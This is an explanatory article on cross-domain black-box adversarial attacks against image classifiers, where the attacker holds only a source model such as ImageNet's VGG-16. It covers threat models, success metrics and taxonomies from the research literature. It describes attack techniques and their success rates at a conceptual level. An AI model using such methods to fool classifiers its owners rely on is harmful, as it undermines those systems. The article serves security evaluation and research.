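# Black-box attacks on a classifier by an attacker who knows only another domain: the threat model and its assumptions

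## Adversarial examples, source models and domains

A black-box attack is an attempt to make a trained machine-learning model produce errors without access to its internals. Most research on such attacks concerns image classifiers, and most of it assumes that the attacker can either send the model images and see its outputs or obtain data like its training data. In a harder case, the attacker can do neither and must design the attack using only a model and data from another domain. For example, an attacker with a model and data from the domain of everyday photographs might target a private classifier of bird species. Such a source-only attacker can succeed only if the two domains share something that the attack exploits.

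### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) denotes it as a function C from inputs to the labels 1 to L. A colour image is represented as a list of numbers from 0 to 255, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for networks trained on the public photograph collection ImageNet, therefore has 150,528 numbers. The network turns these numbers, layer by layer, into one score per label and predicts the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's weights until its predictions on labelled examples are mostly correct. A decision boundary lies where two labels tie for the highest score, and an input that crosses it gets a different label.

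An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a classifier err, though a person would usually still see the same thing in it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), trace early instances to 1988 and to work on linear spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to make such inputs for neural networks. They computed how the output responds to each input value, then changed the values in the direction that pushes the classifier towards an error.

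An untargeted attack seeks any wrong label. If y is the correct label and x′ the altered input, it succeeds when C(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attack seeks one particular label y*, the goal class, and succeeds only when C(x′) = y*. (Most papers call y* the "target class", which invites confusion wherever "target" also refers to the attacked model.)

Researchers also measure success in two ways. The fooling rate is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes under attack. Accuracy under attack is the share that the classifier still labels correctly. The two may not add up to 100%, because an image given the same wrong label before and after the attack counts towards neither.

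The perturbation budget, ε, is the most that an attack may change any single value in the image. With ε = 10 on the 0–255 scale, about 4% of the range, a red value of 120 may end anywhere from 110 to 130. Every other value may also change by up to 10 at the same time, although a value of 4 can fall no lower than 0. For an original image x and an altered image x′, the constraint is written ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where the norm is the largest change to any single value. Attack programs commonly enforce it by clipping. If the attack proposes 190 for a value that started at 120, the program sets it to 130.

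*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports that Gaussian noise with a budget of 10 changed the prediction of VGG-19, a standard ImageNet network, on 23.59% of validation images. Within the same budget, a generator (a network trained once to turn any image into an adversarial example in a single pass) reached 48.47%, although it had been trained on comics to fool a chest X-ray classifier. At a budget of 32, noise alone changed 61.07% of predictions. Interpreting a fooling rate therefore requires knowing the budget, and preferably how often noise of the same size changes predictions.

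The budget assumes that a small enough change leaves the true class of the image alone, so a changed prediction must be the classifier's mistake. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) state this assumption in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. It is usually safe for a change of ten steps out of 255 on a photograph. The budget is a much less reliable description of real attackers, and Carlini and colleagues call the small-change setting "highly limited". Someone who writes a malicious program does not need to keep the edit small, provided the program still works. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimisation. Researchers still use the pixel budget mainly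 because it is exact and anyone can check it.

### Threat models and the main kinds of attack

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker may want the classifier to make any error or to output one chosen label. The attacker's capabilities include the budget and the power to alter an input before it reaches the classifier, which NIST's taxonomy lists as "testing data control". The threat model should itemise what the attacker knows, because "black-box" can describe many different levels of knowledge. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists what an owner might keep secret: the model's architecture, its weights, the training algorithm, the training data, any randomness at test time, and whether outsiders may query the model and what kind of output they get.

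Without a stated threat model, Carlini and colleagues argue, a claim that a defence works is either impossible or trivial to refute. The defender can dismiss any successful attack by saying that the attacker knew too much, while a critic who faces no limits can always replace a picture of a sparrow with a picture of a truck. Claims about attacks also depend on the threat model. A 90% success rate is unremarkable if the attacker has the classifier's weights, but would be alarming if the attacker had never seen its outputs. The survey *Physical AI* (2026), which covers robots and other machines that act in the world, states that success rates are not directly comparable across threat models or objectives.

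The rule matters in practice. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks and found papers that had compared a new attack with older ones that had less to work with. When they gave one of these older attacks the extra models that the newer attack had used, the claim that the newer attack was better no longer held.

If an attacker who knows only the source domain succeeds, that is strong evidence that the classifier is weak, because a better informed attacker with the same powers could ignore the additional information and do the same. If the source-only attacker fails, that is poor evidence that the classifier is safe. A defence that holds against an attacker with full knowledge should hold against an ignorant one, but a defence that holds against an ignorant attacker may not hold against an informed one, as Carlini and colleagues point out. *Obfuscated Gradients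 Give a False Sense of Security* accordingly advises that any compelling threat model for a defence grant the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access, none of which a source-only attacker has.

Three ways of making adversarial examples are common in the literature. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier, including its weights, and uses it to compute whether to raise or lower each pixel value. In a query-based attack, the attacker sees only the classifier's scores or labels and uses them to refine an image over repeated submissions. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. In a transfer attack, the attacker runs a white-box attack on a different model, the source model (also called a surrogate or substitute), and submits the result to the target classifier, hoping that it also errs. NIST's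 taxonomy uses the heading "black-box evasion" only for attackers who can query the classifier, and treats transfer separately.

Two very simple classifiers show how an adversarial example can transfer from one model to another. Each multiplies every pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and outputs "bird" if the total is positive. The attacker lowers the first model's total as far as the budget allows by subtracting ε from every value with a positive weight and adding ε to every value with a negative one. The same change lowers the second model's total wherever the two models' weights have the same sign and raises it wherever the signs differ. If the second model's weights are all the same size and 60% of the signs agree, its total falls by a fifth (0.6 − 0.4) of the largest fall possible, which may be enough to change the output because the effect adds up over 150,528 values. At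 50% agreement, the effects cancel and the attack does not transfer.

The general point also applies to deep networks, although they are not sums of this kind and no single set of signs describes them. Suya and colleagues write that a transfer attack depends on how similar the two models are, at least in the decision boundaries that matter, and on whether the attack finds examples that generalise beyond the model used to make them. Vassilev and colleagues cite several studies in which different models learned intersecting boundaries. They also cite work according to which transfer depends on how vulnerable the target classifier is and how complex the source model is. Similarity is therefore only part of the explanation, and an attack may succeed against a vulnerable target even if the source model is a rather poor imitation of it.

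Adversarial examples transfer between networks with different architectures and between networks trained on different subsets of a dataset. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* takes both results as established by earlier work. But two networks trained on separate halves of ImageNet still learn the same thousand categories from the same kind of photograph, so they very likely have something in common. That can't be assumed of a source model that learned a different task from a different kind of image.

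### What makes two domains different

A domain is the usual way to make "something else from other pictures" precise. It consists of an input distribution (which images occur and how often), a label set (the permitted answers) and a labelling rule (the right answer for each image). *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) similarly defines a domain as the combination of an input space, an output space and a probability distribution, and two domains differ if any of these differs. The three-part description comes from factoring the joint probability of an image x and a label y into p(x), the input distribution, and p(y|x), the labelling rule.

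The rule can give a probability for each label instead of a single label, as in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026). A strict function is the special case in which one label has all the probability. The probabilistic version is more realistic for birds, since even experts may disagree about a blurred photograph of a young gull.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning* (2019) uses "domain" more narrowly, for only the inputs and their distribution, and calls the label set together with the decision function a "task". A bird classifier and a dog classifier then differ in both domain and task, whereas under the three-part definition a difference in labels alone makes the domains different.

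Two domains can differ only in their inputs, which statisticians call covariate shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a model trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons. The two labels still mean the same thing, but the cartoons look very different from the training photographs.

A difference in the labelling rule alone, usually called concept shift, is harder to notice because the inputs don't show it. *A Survey on Transfer Learning in Natural Language Processing* (2020) gives the example of a product review that counts as negative in one task and as neutral in another. Even if the reviews come from the same source and the two tasks use the same list of labels, a model that is perfect on the first task makes mistakes on the second.

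The same survey illustrates a difference in the label set by contrasting reviews with binary labels and reviews sorted into several categories. An equivalent for images would be one collection of bird photographs that one owner sorts into "waterbird" and "landbird" and another sorts into 200 species. Strictly, the labeling rule changes along with the label set, because the rule assigns labels from that set. The example still works because the coarse labels merge the fine ones, so the two rules never contradict each other.

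Pure cases like these are rare. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) holds that nearly all real shifts mix changes in the inputs, the label frequencies and the labelling rule, in unknown proportions. Differences between labelling rules are also awkward to measure. *NICO++* (2022), a benchmark for models that must cope with new domains, scores the difference between two rules by the loss from using one domain's rule on the other domain's data. This works when both rules use the same list of labels. If one rule's labels include "pickup truck" and "teapot" and the other's are species of warbler, the comparison has no obvious meaning until somebody decides which labels correspond.

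### The running example: ImageNet against a bird classifier

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, test an attacker who knows only another domain. The attacker has the ImageNet training set, about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and a network already trained on it, such as VGG-16, which anyone can download. One of the targets is a classifier trained on CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 200 bird species. The attacker may change each pixel value by at most 10, and the researchers measure how many of 5,740 test photographs the bird classifier still labels correctly.

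In an experiment, the researchers have access to the bird classifier. It stands in for a private one because they are not allowed to use the classifier, its outputs or its training photographs when they design the attack.

This pairing combines all the differences described above. ImageNet covers most of the common categories of everyday life, while the bird dataset contains only birds. The bird images are 448 by 448 pixels instead of 224 by 224, which makes 602,112 numbers per image, four times as many. The attacker has never seen the list of 200 species. The rule also differs, because telling one sparrow from another can depend on a stripe above the eye, a detail that a model trained to sort a thousand everyday categories may not have learned to detect.

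Other targets in the same study are further from ImageNet in some respects. One is a classifier for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, which has ten classes and images of 32 by 32 pixels. Its pixel values spread only about half as widely around their average as ImageNet's. Zhang and colleagues treat this difference in pixel statistics as an obstacle to transfer, separate from what the images show.

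In the bird example, the attacker can alter a photograph of a warbler and check the result on VGG-16, which sorts images into ImageNet's classes. The attacker never learns whether the altered photograph makes the bird classifier predict the wrong species, because it returns no output to them.

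## The threat model stated formally

### The condition for a successful attack

Zhang and colleagues state the problem of the bird attacker, and of any attacker like them, as one condition on a function M that takes an image and returns an altered one:

f_t(M(x_t)) ≠ f_t(x_t), subject to ‖M(x_t) − x_t‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f_t is the target classifier, such as the private bird classifier, and χ_t (chi) is the distribution of images on which its owner trained it. x_t is one unaltered image from that distribution, such as a photograph of a warbler, and M(x_t) is the altered image. The first half of the condition requires the predicted label to change, and the second half is the perturbation budget.

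A white-box attacker could have the same condition, but the source-only attacker is more limited in how they may choose M. The full notation for M is M_θ*, where θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside M and θ* for the values the attacker chooses. The attacker must derive θ* solely from the source model f_s and the source distribution χ_s, which are VGG-16 and ImageNet in the bird example.

In Zhang and colleagues' own attack, M has two parts. A generator G proposes an altered image, and a clipping step brings the proposal within the budget:

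M(x_t) = min(x_t + ε, max(G(x_t), x_t − ε))

Clipping involves no classifier, so the attacker can guarantee the second half of the condition for every image in advance. They can't check the first half, because it contains f_t. They have to train the generator on a substitute goal that they can compute on f_s, which here is to disrupt the features in one of its middle layers.

M can be a fixed procedure instead of a trained network. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard white-box attack that Zhang and colleagues run for comparison, changes an image in small steps, using f_s to compute the direction of each step. The attack itself needs no training, so M is the whole procedure, including f_s, the step size of 4 and the 100 steps. The formulation covers PGD as long as the step size and number of steps, like f_s, come from the source domain alone.

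Zhang and colleagues call M a "threat model" and describe generators as a way of building one. Elsewhere they use the term in its usual sense, for the assumptions about the attacker, as *Defense That Attacks* (2025) does for an ordinary transfer attack. The two senses need to be kept separate because M and the assumptions can change independently. For example, a better generator is a new M under the same assumptions, and allowing ten queries changes the assumptions even if M stays the same. M is better called an attack map, which leaves "threat model" for the assumptions.

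### The game in four steps

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that "adversarial example" has a clear meaning only within a game between an attacker and a defender, with rules about who knows what and who moves first. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, write out such a game in the style of cryptography. For the source-only attacker, four steps are enough:

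1. The owner trains f_t on data from the target domain.
2. The attacker receives f_s, source data and ε, and fixes M.
3. An image x_t from the target distribution arrives, and the attacker submits M(x_t).
4. The attacker wins if f_t(M(x_t)) ≠ f_t(x_t).

The attacker fixes the map M before seeing any target image and uses it unchanged on all of them. An attacker who could revise M after each of the 5,740 photographs in the bird test set would have an easier task, because they would accumulate thousands of unlabeled images from the target distribution. M's output can still depend on the image, so a generator may change a warbler and a gull in different ways.

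The attacker doesn't choose the image in step 3 either, but receives one drawn from the data distribution. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish this kind of attacker from one who picks the starting point. A real attacker may have more freedom, for instance to submit a blurred photograph that the classifier might misclassify even without changes.

The game also allows only one submission per image. *NAT* (2025), a later study of generators in the cross-domain setting, reports an average accuracy under attack, across three fine-grained datasets, of 40.94% with one submission per image, 17.97% with ten and 12.38% with forty. Only the first figure is comparable with the results of Zhang and colleagues, because the other two give the attacker ten or forty chances to fool the classifier on each image.

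The owner moves first in the game above, but the attacker sees nothing of that move and would choose the same M if the order were reversed. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the defender has a significant advantage if the attacker moves first. An attack procedure that doesn't depend on the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. A source-only attack map is such a procedure, so moving first would disadvantage the attacker only if the owner obtained M, or enough of its outputs, before training. Zhang and colleagues attack conventionally trained classifiers, so their results apply to an owner who has never seen the attack.

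In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) measured how much an owner gains by training on the outputs of an attack that adds one fixed pattern to every image. They continued training an ImageNet network on a mixture of clean images and images with such patterns, and the fooling rate fell modestly, from 93.7% to 76.2%. However, they measured the second rate with a new pattern computed on the retrained network. A source-only attacker has no access to that network and would have to keep using the old pattern, so the owner would probably gain more than this experiment suggests.

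### What "no target data" excludes

Fenaux and Kerschbaum separate three kinds of data that an attacker might hold: the target classifier's training data, other samples from the same distribution, and samples from any other distribution. They place the cross-domain attack of Zhang and colleagues under "other data". "No target data" therefore excludes both the training set and other samples from its distribution. For example, it excludes new photographs of the same 200 bird species, even if the classifier's owner never used those photographs.

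The attacker also does not know the target's labels or how many there are. An attacker who knows that there are 200 classes, for example, can train a source model with the same number of outputs. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) counts the number of classes among the kinds of prior knowledge that violate the black-box assumption, and finds that existing attacks inadvertently rely on it and on the target's training dataset.

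The attacker also isn't given the correct label of the image under attack. In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's game, an attacker who starts from a real image receives its true label, but in Zhang and colleagues' formulation M receives only x_t. The species name would often be useless to this attacker anyway, because VGG-16 has no output for many of the 200 species. Ordinary transfer attacks don't have this problem. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) assumes that the source and target models solve identical tasks, so one correct label works for both.

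The exclusion must also cover source models trained on target data, since they give the attacker much of what the data would. Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, find this fault in several earlier attacks that claimed to work across domains. Their designers trained a generator on images from one dataset, but computed its training loss with a classifier already trained on the supposedly unknown target dataset. Gonçalves and colleagues call this data leakage and argue that it makes such attacks ineffective against truly private models.

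Fenaux and Kerschbaum's table lists Zhang and colleagues' cross-domain attacker as knowing the owner's training function and a set of possible architectures for the target classifier. But Zhang and colleagues' formulation does not assume that the attacker knows either, and an attacker who knows only the source domain would not know them.

The attacker does have the one image to be altered. *Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) calls this "constitutive of the task", because nobody can corrupt an example without having it. The attacker in that paper also has other resources, including a reference dataset similar to the target's training data. The source-only attacker can tell from the image that the classifier deals with birds, but M is already fixed by then.

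The exception is a universal perturbation, a single pattern v that the attacker adds to every image, so that M(x_t) = x_t + v and the attacker never has to look at x_t. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed such a pattern for each of six ImageNet networks to which they had full access. With a budget of 10, the patterns changed the predicted label of between 77.8% and 93.7% of validation images, depending on the network. These results show that a pattern can work without knowledge of the particular image, but because the attackers knew both the network and its domain, they don't show whether it would still work in a different domain.

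The attacker must also know the input format, although Zhang and colleagues do not list it as a separate assumption. A budget of 10 is meaningful only if the attacker knows that pixel values run from 0 to 255. A pattern made for images of 224 by 224 pixels doesn't fit a bird photograph of 448 by 448, so an attacker with a universal perturbation must know the size in step 2 or choose a way to rescale. Zhang and colleagues' generator returns an image of the same size as its input, so an attacker who uses it doesn't need to know the size until the photograph arrives.

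### What counts as a success

The attacker wins in step 4 if the prediction changes, but other definitions of success are also in use. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts these definitions by what the new prediction f(x′) must differ from. Let c(x) be the true label of an image x.

- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x), so the classifier contradicts its earlier answer.
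- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x), so the answer is wrong for the original image.
- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the answer is wrong for the altered image.

Zhang and colleagues define success as prediction change, but they report accuracy over the whole test set after the attack, which measures success under the corrupted-instance definition. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that researchers usually can't measure success under the error-region definition because nobody has labelled the altered images.

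All three definitions agree if the classifier was right on the original input and the alteration does not change the true label. The second assumption is reasonable for birds at ε = 10. If it fails, the definitions can disagree completely. Diochnos and colleagues study classifiers that answer "yes" only when all of a chosen set of bits are 1. Suppose there are ten such bits and the true rule is the same. The classifier is perfect, so no alteration can make it err. But flipping about five bits is enough, on average, to change its answer, so it counts as vulnerable under prediction change.

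The first assumption fails much more often in practice. One of the bird classifiers in Zhang and colleagues' study has an accuracy of 87.35% before any attack, so it mislabels about one photograph in eight. These errors affect the measures. In an invented example with 1,000 images, the classifier labels 900 correctly before the attack.

| Before the attack | Images | Label changes under attack | Correct under attack |
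|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 900 | 510 | 390 |
| Wrong | 100 | 60 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 570 | 400 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 40%. The fooling rate is 57%, because 570 of the 1,000 labels change. Success on initially correct images is 510 out of 900, or 56.7%. Of the 60 changes among the initially wrong images, 50 replace one error with another and 10 correct an error. The fooling rate counts those 10 as successes for the attacker, although they raise the accuracy. The definition in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) explicitly allows the first prediction to be wrong and the new one to be right.

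A reader can't convert one measure into another without such a table. If we know only that accuracy on 1,000 images fell from 90% to 40%, the fooling rate could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. It is 50% if 500 images lose their correct label and no other labels change. It is 70% if all 100 initial errors become correct, because 600 other images must then become misclassified, for a total of 700 changed labels. Attacks seldom correct that many errors, but even a gap of five points is larger than many differences between competing attacks.

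Some papers instead report the share of altered images that the classifier gets wrong, which is 60% here. That figure includes 90 images that the classifier also got wrong before they were altered. Fenaux and Kerschbaum object that this rate makes attacks look stronger when the classifier is already poor. They propose squaring the error rate under attack and subtracting the square of the error rate on clean images, which gives 0.6² − 0.1² = 0.35.

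This score is useful in that it is negative when the attack does worse than leaving the images alone, but it doesn't fully remove the fault. An attack that raises the error rate from 10% to 30% scores 0.08, while one that raises it from 40% to 60% scores 0.20, so the same 20-point increase gives a higher score against the worse classifier. Reporting the clean accuracy beside the accuracy under attack, as Zhang and colleagues do, is simpler and loses less information.

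### For which targets the attacker claims success

The published condition concerns a single image, and no attack succeeds on every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues make the missing quantifier explicit for universal perturbations by requiring the label to change for "most" images. The same can be done here:

P(f_t(M(x_t)) ≠ f_t(x_t)) ≥ 1 − δ, for x_t drawn from χ_t

The probability on the left is the fooling rate, and δ is the failure rate the attacker tolerates. The hypothetical classifier above meets this condition when δ is at least 0.43.

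A second quantifier is missing, and it matters more for an attacker who doesn't know the target. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether M is supposed to succeed on one named target, on every target in some class, or on average over a class. With VGG-16 as the source model, their basic attack leaves an average accuracy of 59.94% on four datasets of everyday objects and digits. Accuracy is 22.47% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, but 90.44% on the house numbers of SVHN, so the owner of a house-number reader would learn very little from the average.

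A complete claim about an attack must specify a class of targets, each consisting of a distribution χ_t and a classifier f_t. Naming only the domain is not enough, because the same attack leaves accuracies of 32.74%, 52.99% and 58.04% on three bird classifiers with different architectures. The class cannot include every classifier. For example, no attack can change the prediction of a classifier that gives every image the same label.

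Bose and colleagues define an explicit scope for an attacker with more knowledge. Their attacker knows a class F that contains the target classifier, such as all DenseNets, and seeks the generator that does best against the classifier in F that is hardest to fool. They prove that an optimal generator exists and is effective against every member of F, but the proof requires F to be convex (any weighted average of two members must also be a member) and the generator to be unrestricted. Neural networks of a fixed architecture do not form a convex class. The result also takes the images to be attacked as given, so it would not carry over directly to an attacker who does not know their distribution either.

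Zhang and colleagues test the attack on 13 target classifiers, using seven datasets. It lowers accuracy on all 13, by amounts that vary greatly. They conclude by warning owners, "Your deployed model is not safe", even if the owners leak no information. Read literally, that is a claim about every deployed classifier, which 13 examples can't establish.

Step 2 of the game requires the attacker to choose a single M that works for every target in the class, whatever the class is. This is much harder than finding a separate M for each target. Zhang and colleagues, for example, present two refinements of their basic method, one of which does better on average on the coarse-grained datasets and the other on the fine-grained ones. An attacker who doesn't know which kind of classifier they face has to commit to one version, so picking the best figure for each dataset would overstate what they can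 achieve.

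## How this attacker compares with other black-box attackers

### The taxonomy of Suya and colleagues

The source-only attacker is one of many attackers that the literature calls black-box. Suya and colleagues sort the 164 attacks in their survey along four axes:

- Query access: whether the attacker can query the target classifier before submitting the final image.
- Feedback: what a query returns, which may be only the predicted label, the scores of the k highest-scoring labels, or the scores of all labels.
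- Quality of auxiliary data: how far the attacker's initial data overlap with the target's training distribution, in the images or in the labels. The overlap can be none, partial or complete.
- Quantity of auxiliary data: whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model, such as a classifier or a generator.

Overlap here means overlap between distributions, so an attacker with new photographs from the same source has complete overlap even if none of the photographs are the same. The boundary between sufficient and insufficient data is loosely defined. Suya and colleagues suggest, for example, that an attacker might call data sufficient if a classifier trained on them comes within a chosen margin of the target's accuracy.

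Suya and colleagues treat pre-trained models as a sub-axis. If an attack uses only a pre-trained model, they judge quality by the data that model was trained on and set the quantity of the attacker's own data to zero. An attacker who downloaded a network trained on the owner's bird photographs would therefore count as having complete overlap, despite having none of the photographs.

The source-only attacker can't query the classifier, so the feedback axis doesn't apply. For attackers with no queries, no overlap and insufficient data, the survey found only one attack that works without a pre-trained model. It manipulates the frequencies of the image (its coarse and fine patterns). About a dozen others use a model pre-trained on a different domain, with a loss function designed to handle the mismatch.

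The cell for no queries, no overlap and sufficient data is empty in the survey by Suya and colleagues. They write that, to their knowledge, no attack assumes sufficient data with partial or no overlap, although the situation is "likely to be common in practice". Their example is an attacker who uses ImageNet against a medical image classifier. But Zhang and colleagues do nearly the same against other targets. They train their generator on about 1.2 million ImageNet images because an attacker who has them has "no reason not to take full advantage of them". The survey lists their paper under insufficient data.

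The survey probably lists Zhang and colleagues' paper under insufficient data because of how it treats pre-trained models. Suya and colleagues state that attacks with a pre-trained source model use no additional data. This is true of PGD on VGG-16, which needs only the network and the image under attack, but not of Zhang and colleagues' generator, which also learns from the ImageNet images. The survey's own definition counts data as sufficient if they can be used to train a generative model that helps the attack, so the paper belongs in the empty cell. So does *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, which also trains generators on images from another domain and which the survey also lists under insufficient data.

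The claim is therefore wrong for attackers who cannot query the classifier. It may still be right for those who can, because the survey found no attack that combines queries with plenty of data from a different or partly different distribution.

The survey also lists Zhang and colleagues under both no overlap and partial overlap, which is easier to justify. The attacker can't use target data, but the source domain may still happen to resemble the target domain. ImageNet, for example, contains many photographs of birds, so it partly overlaps with a bird classifier's data, but it has very little in common with a collection of house numbers. The right cell therefore depends on the target as well as the attack, and an attacker who doesn't know the target can't tell which cell applies. This matters to the attacker because, according to Suya and colleagues, attacks with partial overlap do better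 than attacks with none.

### The eight cases of the DUMB model

For *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) wanted to test the models of large IT companies with transfer attacks. They needed a source model but didn't know what data, class balance or architecture the companies had used. Their DUMB attacker model is named after these three unknowns: dataset sources, model architecture and balance. Each can match or differ between attacker and owner, which gives eight cases.

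| Case | Dataset source | Architecture | Class balance | How the case could arise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | same | same | same | The attacker learns the owner's set-up, or both make the standard choices |
| C2 | same | same | different | The owner rebalances a standard dataset to improve the model |
| C3 | same | different | same | Several architectures are about equally good, and the two sides choose different ones |
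| C4 | same | different | different | The owner chooses another architecture and also rebalances the data |
| C5 | different | same | same | Each side has its own data for a naturally balanced task and uses the standard architecture |
| C6 | different | same | different | Each side collects data in its own way, with different balances as a result |
| C7 | different | different | same | Datasets and architectures differ, but the balance happens to match |
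| C8 | different | different | different | Nothing matches |

Alecci and colleagues equate C1 with a white-box attack. This is exactly right in their experiments. They train one model for each combination of conditions, so in C1 the attacker's model and the target are the same. In general it is a simplification, because two networks trained by the same recipe can end up with different weights.

Even in C8, which the researchers call the worst case for the attacker, the attacker has the same classification task as the target. The definitions of C5, C6 and C7 explicitly require this. The definition of C8 does not mention the task, but the experiments keep it fixed. The three tasks are telling bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, the researchers collected one set of images through Bing and another through Google, and trained 24 models from two sources, three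 architectures and four class balances. They used each model to attack only the models for its own task.

In a typical C8 pair, the attacker might use an AlexNet trained on 3,500 cat and 3,500 dog images from Bing to attack a VGG network trained on 875 cat and 3,500 dog images from Google. Both networks classify images as cat or dog, and the attacker knows this. Even so, Alecci and colleagues found that such mismatches considerably weaken attacks.

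An attack from ImageNet on a bird classifier doesn't fit any of the eight rows. The dataset sources differ and the architectures may too, but comparing the balance of a thousand everyday categories with that of 200 species makes little sense. To include this attack, the DUMB model would need a fourth condition for the task, and C8 would no longer be the worst case. Alecci and colleagues mention perturbations computed on one task and used on another, but only in their review of earlier work, as a way around the lack of suitable training data.

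Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, relax the assumption of shared labels. Their attacker collects data and chooses labels independently of the classifier's owner, and both may overlap with the owner's to an unknown degree. The attacker can send altered images but never sees a response, directly or indirectly.

To simulate this with CIFAR-100, the researchers give the source model and the target classifier 50 classes each and vary how many they share. They find that success does not rise steadily with the overlap. They measure success on images from the shared classes, so the two models always have some classes in common. They also give the attacker the same architecture as the owner. A source-only attacker may share no classes with the target and may not know its architecture.

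### Features and leverage in the FAIL model

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, consider two further limits on an attacker, which are easy to overlook in work on images. FAIL stands for features, algorithms, instances and leverage. For each, the researchers pose questions that an experimenter should answer before testing an attack:

- Features: which properties of the input could the owner keep secret, and can the attacker obtain their exact values?
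- Algorithms: does the attacker know the type of model, the training algorithm and the weights?
- Instances: does the attacker know all, some or none of the training examples, and are the known ones enough to train a robust classifier?
- Leverage: which features can the attacker change, and what side effects do the changes have?

A commercial malware detector, for example, may have a publicly known architecture and use some known features, such as a program's system calls, along with a secret reputation score. An attacker who doesn't know about the score has only an approximate picture of the detector. Leverage is a separate limit, because an attacker may be able to read a feature but not change it, and the unchanged features can cancel the effect of the changed ones.

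The source-only attacker knows very little about the target's algorithm or training instances, but has strong feature knowledge and leverage. Because the input is the image itself, the attacker can read every pixel value and change each one by up to ε. The threat model might therefore be hard to apply to malware, where an attacker who knows only another domain would probably not know all the features either.

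FAIL has no separate dimension for the task, and it treats the number of queries as a constraint on the attacker's budget rather than as knowledge. It describes the attacker's instances mainly by their overlap with the owner's. That overlap is zero both for an attacker with new photographs of the same 200 bird species and for one with only ImageNet, though the two are in quite different positions. The quality axis of Suya and colleagues does distinguish them.

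### An attacker with several source domains

Qin, Xiong and colleagues (2021) define the generalized transferable attack in *Adversarial Attack across Datasets*. Their attacker knows as little about the target as the source-only attacker but has more resources, namely several datasets with different labels and image sizes, and trained models for each. The attacker must alter an image from an unknown dataset so that an unknown model changes its prediction.

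The attacker doesn't know the image size in advance either. Qin and colleagues criticise an earlier cross-domain setting for assuming that source and target models take images of the same size. Zhang and colleagues' experiments largely avoid this objection, because their ImageNet generator attacks images ranging from 32 by 32 to 448 by 448 pixels.

Having several domains lets the attacker rehearse. Qin and colleagues use the source models and images to imitate unknown targets, and train one network, a universal surrogate, so that images altered to confuse it also fool the source models. The attacker doesn't know the correct label of a new image, so the attack maximises the entropy of the network's output:

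−Σ dᵢ log dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the probability the network gives its i-th output. Entropy is highest when all outputs are equally probable, so the attack makes the network as uncertain as possible. The attack requires neither the correct label nor the target's list of labels.

The resulting noise looked much the same on different images, even from different datasets, and consisted mainly of three sine waves, one for each colour channel. Qin and colleagues then built a simpler attack that optimises only these three waves, and it worked about as well. This suggests that an attacker may gain little from fitting the noise to each image.

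The experiments use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two parts of TieredImageNet, which are less varied than the definition allows. In one configuration, the sources are the two CIFAR datasets and one part of TieredImageNet, and the other part is the unknown dataset. The two parts have no categories in common, but they come from the same larger collection, which gives the attacker an advantage that is missing when the source is ImageNet and the unknown dataset is house numbers.

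Qin and colleagues also discuss the "no-box" attacker, who has neither a large training set nor models trained on one. This attacker collects a small set of images and trains a substitute model on them. Suya and colleagues place no-box attacks under complete overlap and insufficient data, meaning that the attacker has few images but draws them from the target's distribution. Despite the name, a no-box attacker knows more about the target's data than a source-only attacker does.

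### Whether such an attacker is realistic

Zhang and colleagues present the source-only attacker as more practical than the usual black-box attackers. They argue that owners do not reveal their models or training data, and that queries are expensive and alert the owner. The attacker is then left with public resources such as ImageNet and the models trained on it.

The assumption that the attacker doesn't know the target model is mostly sound. Richards and colleagues point out that companies often publish what type of model they use, but an attacker who knows the architecture still lacks the weights. Knowing that the target is a ResNet mainly helps the attacker choose a source model.

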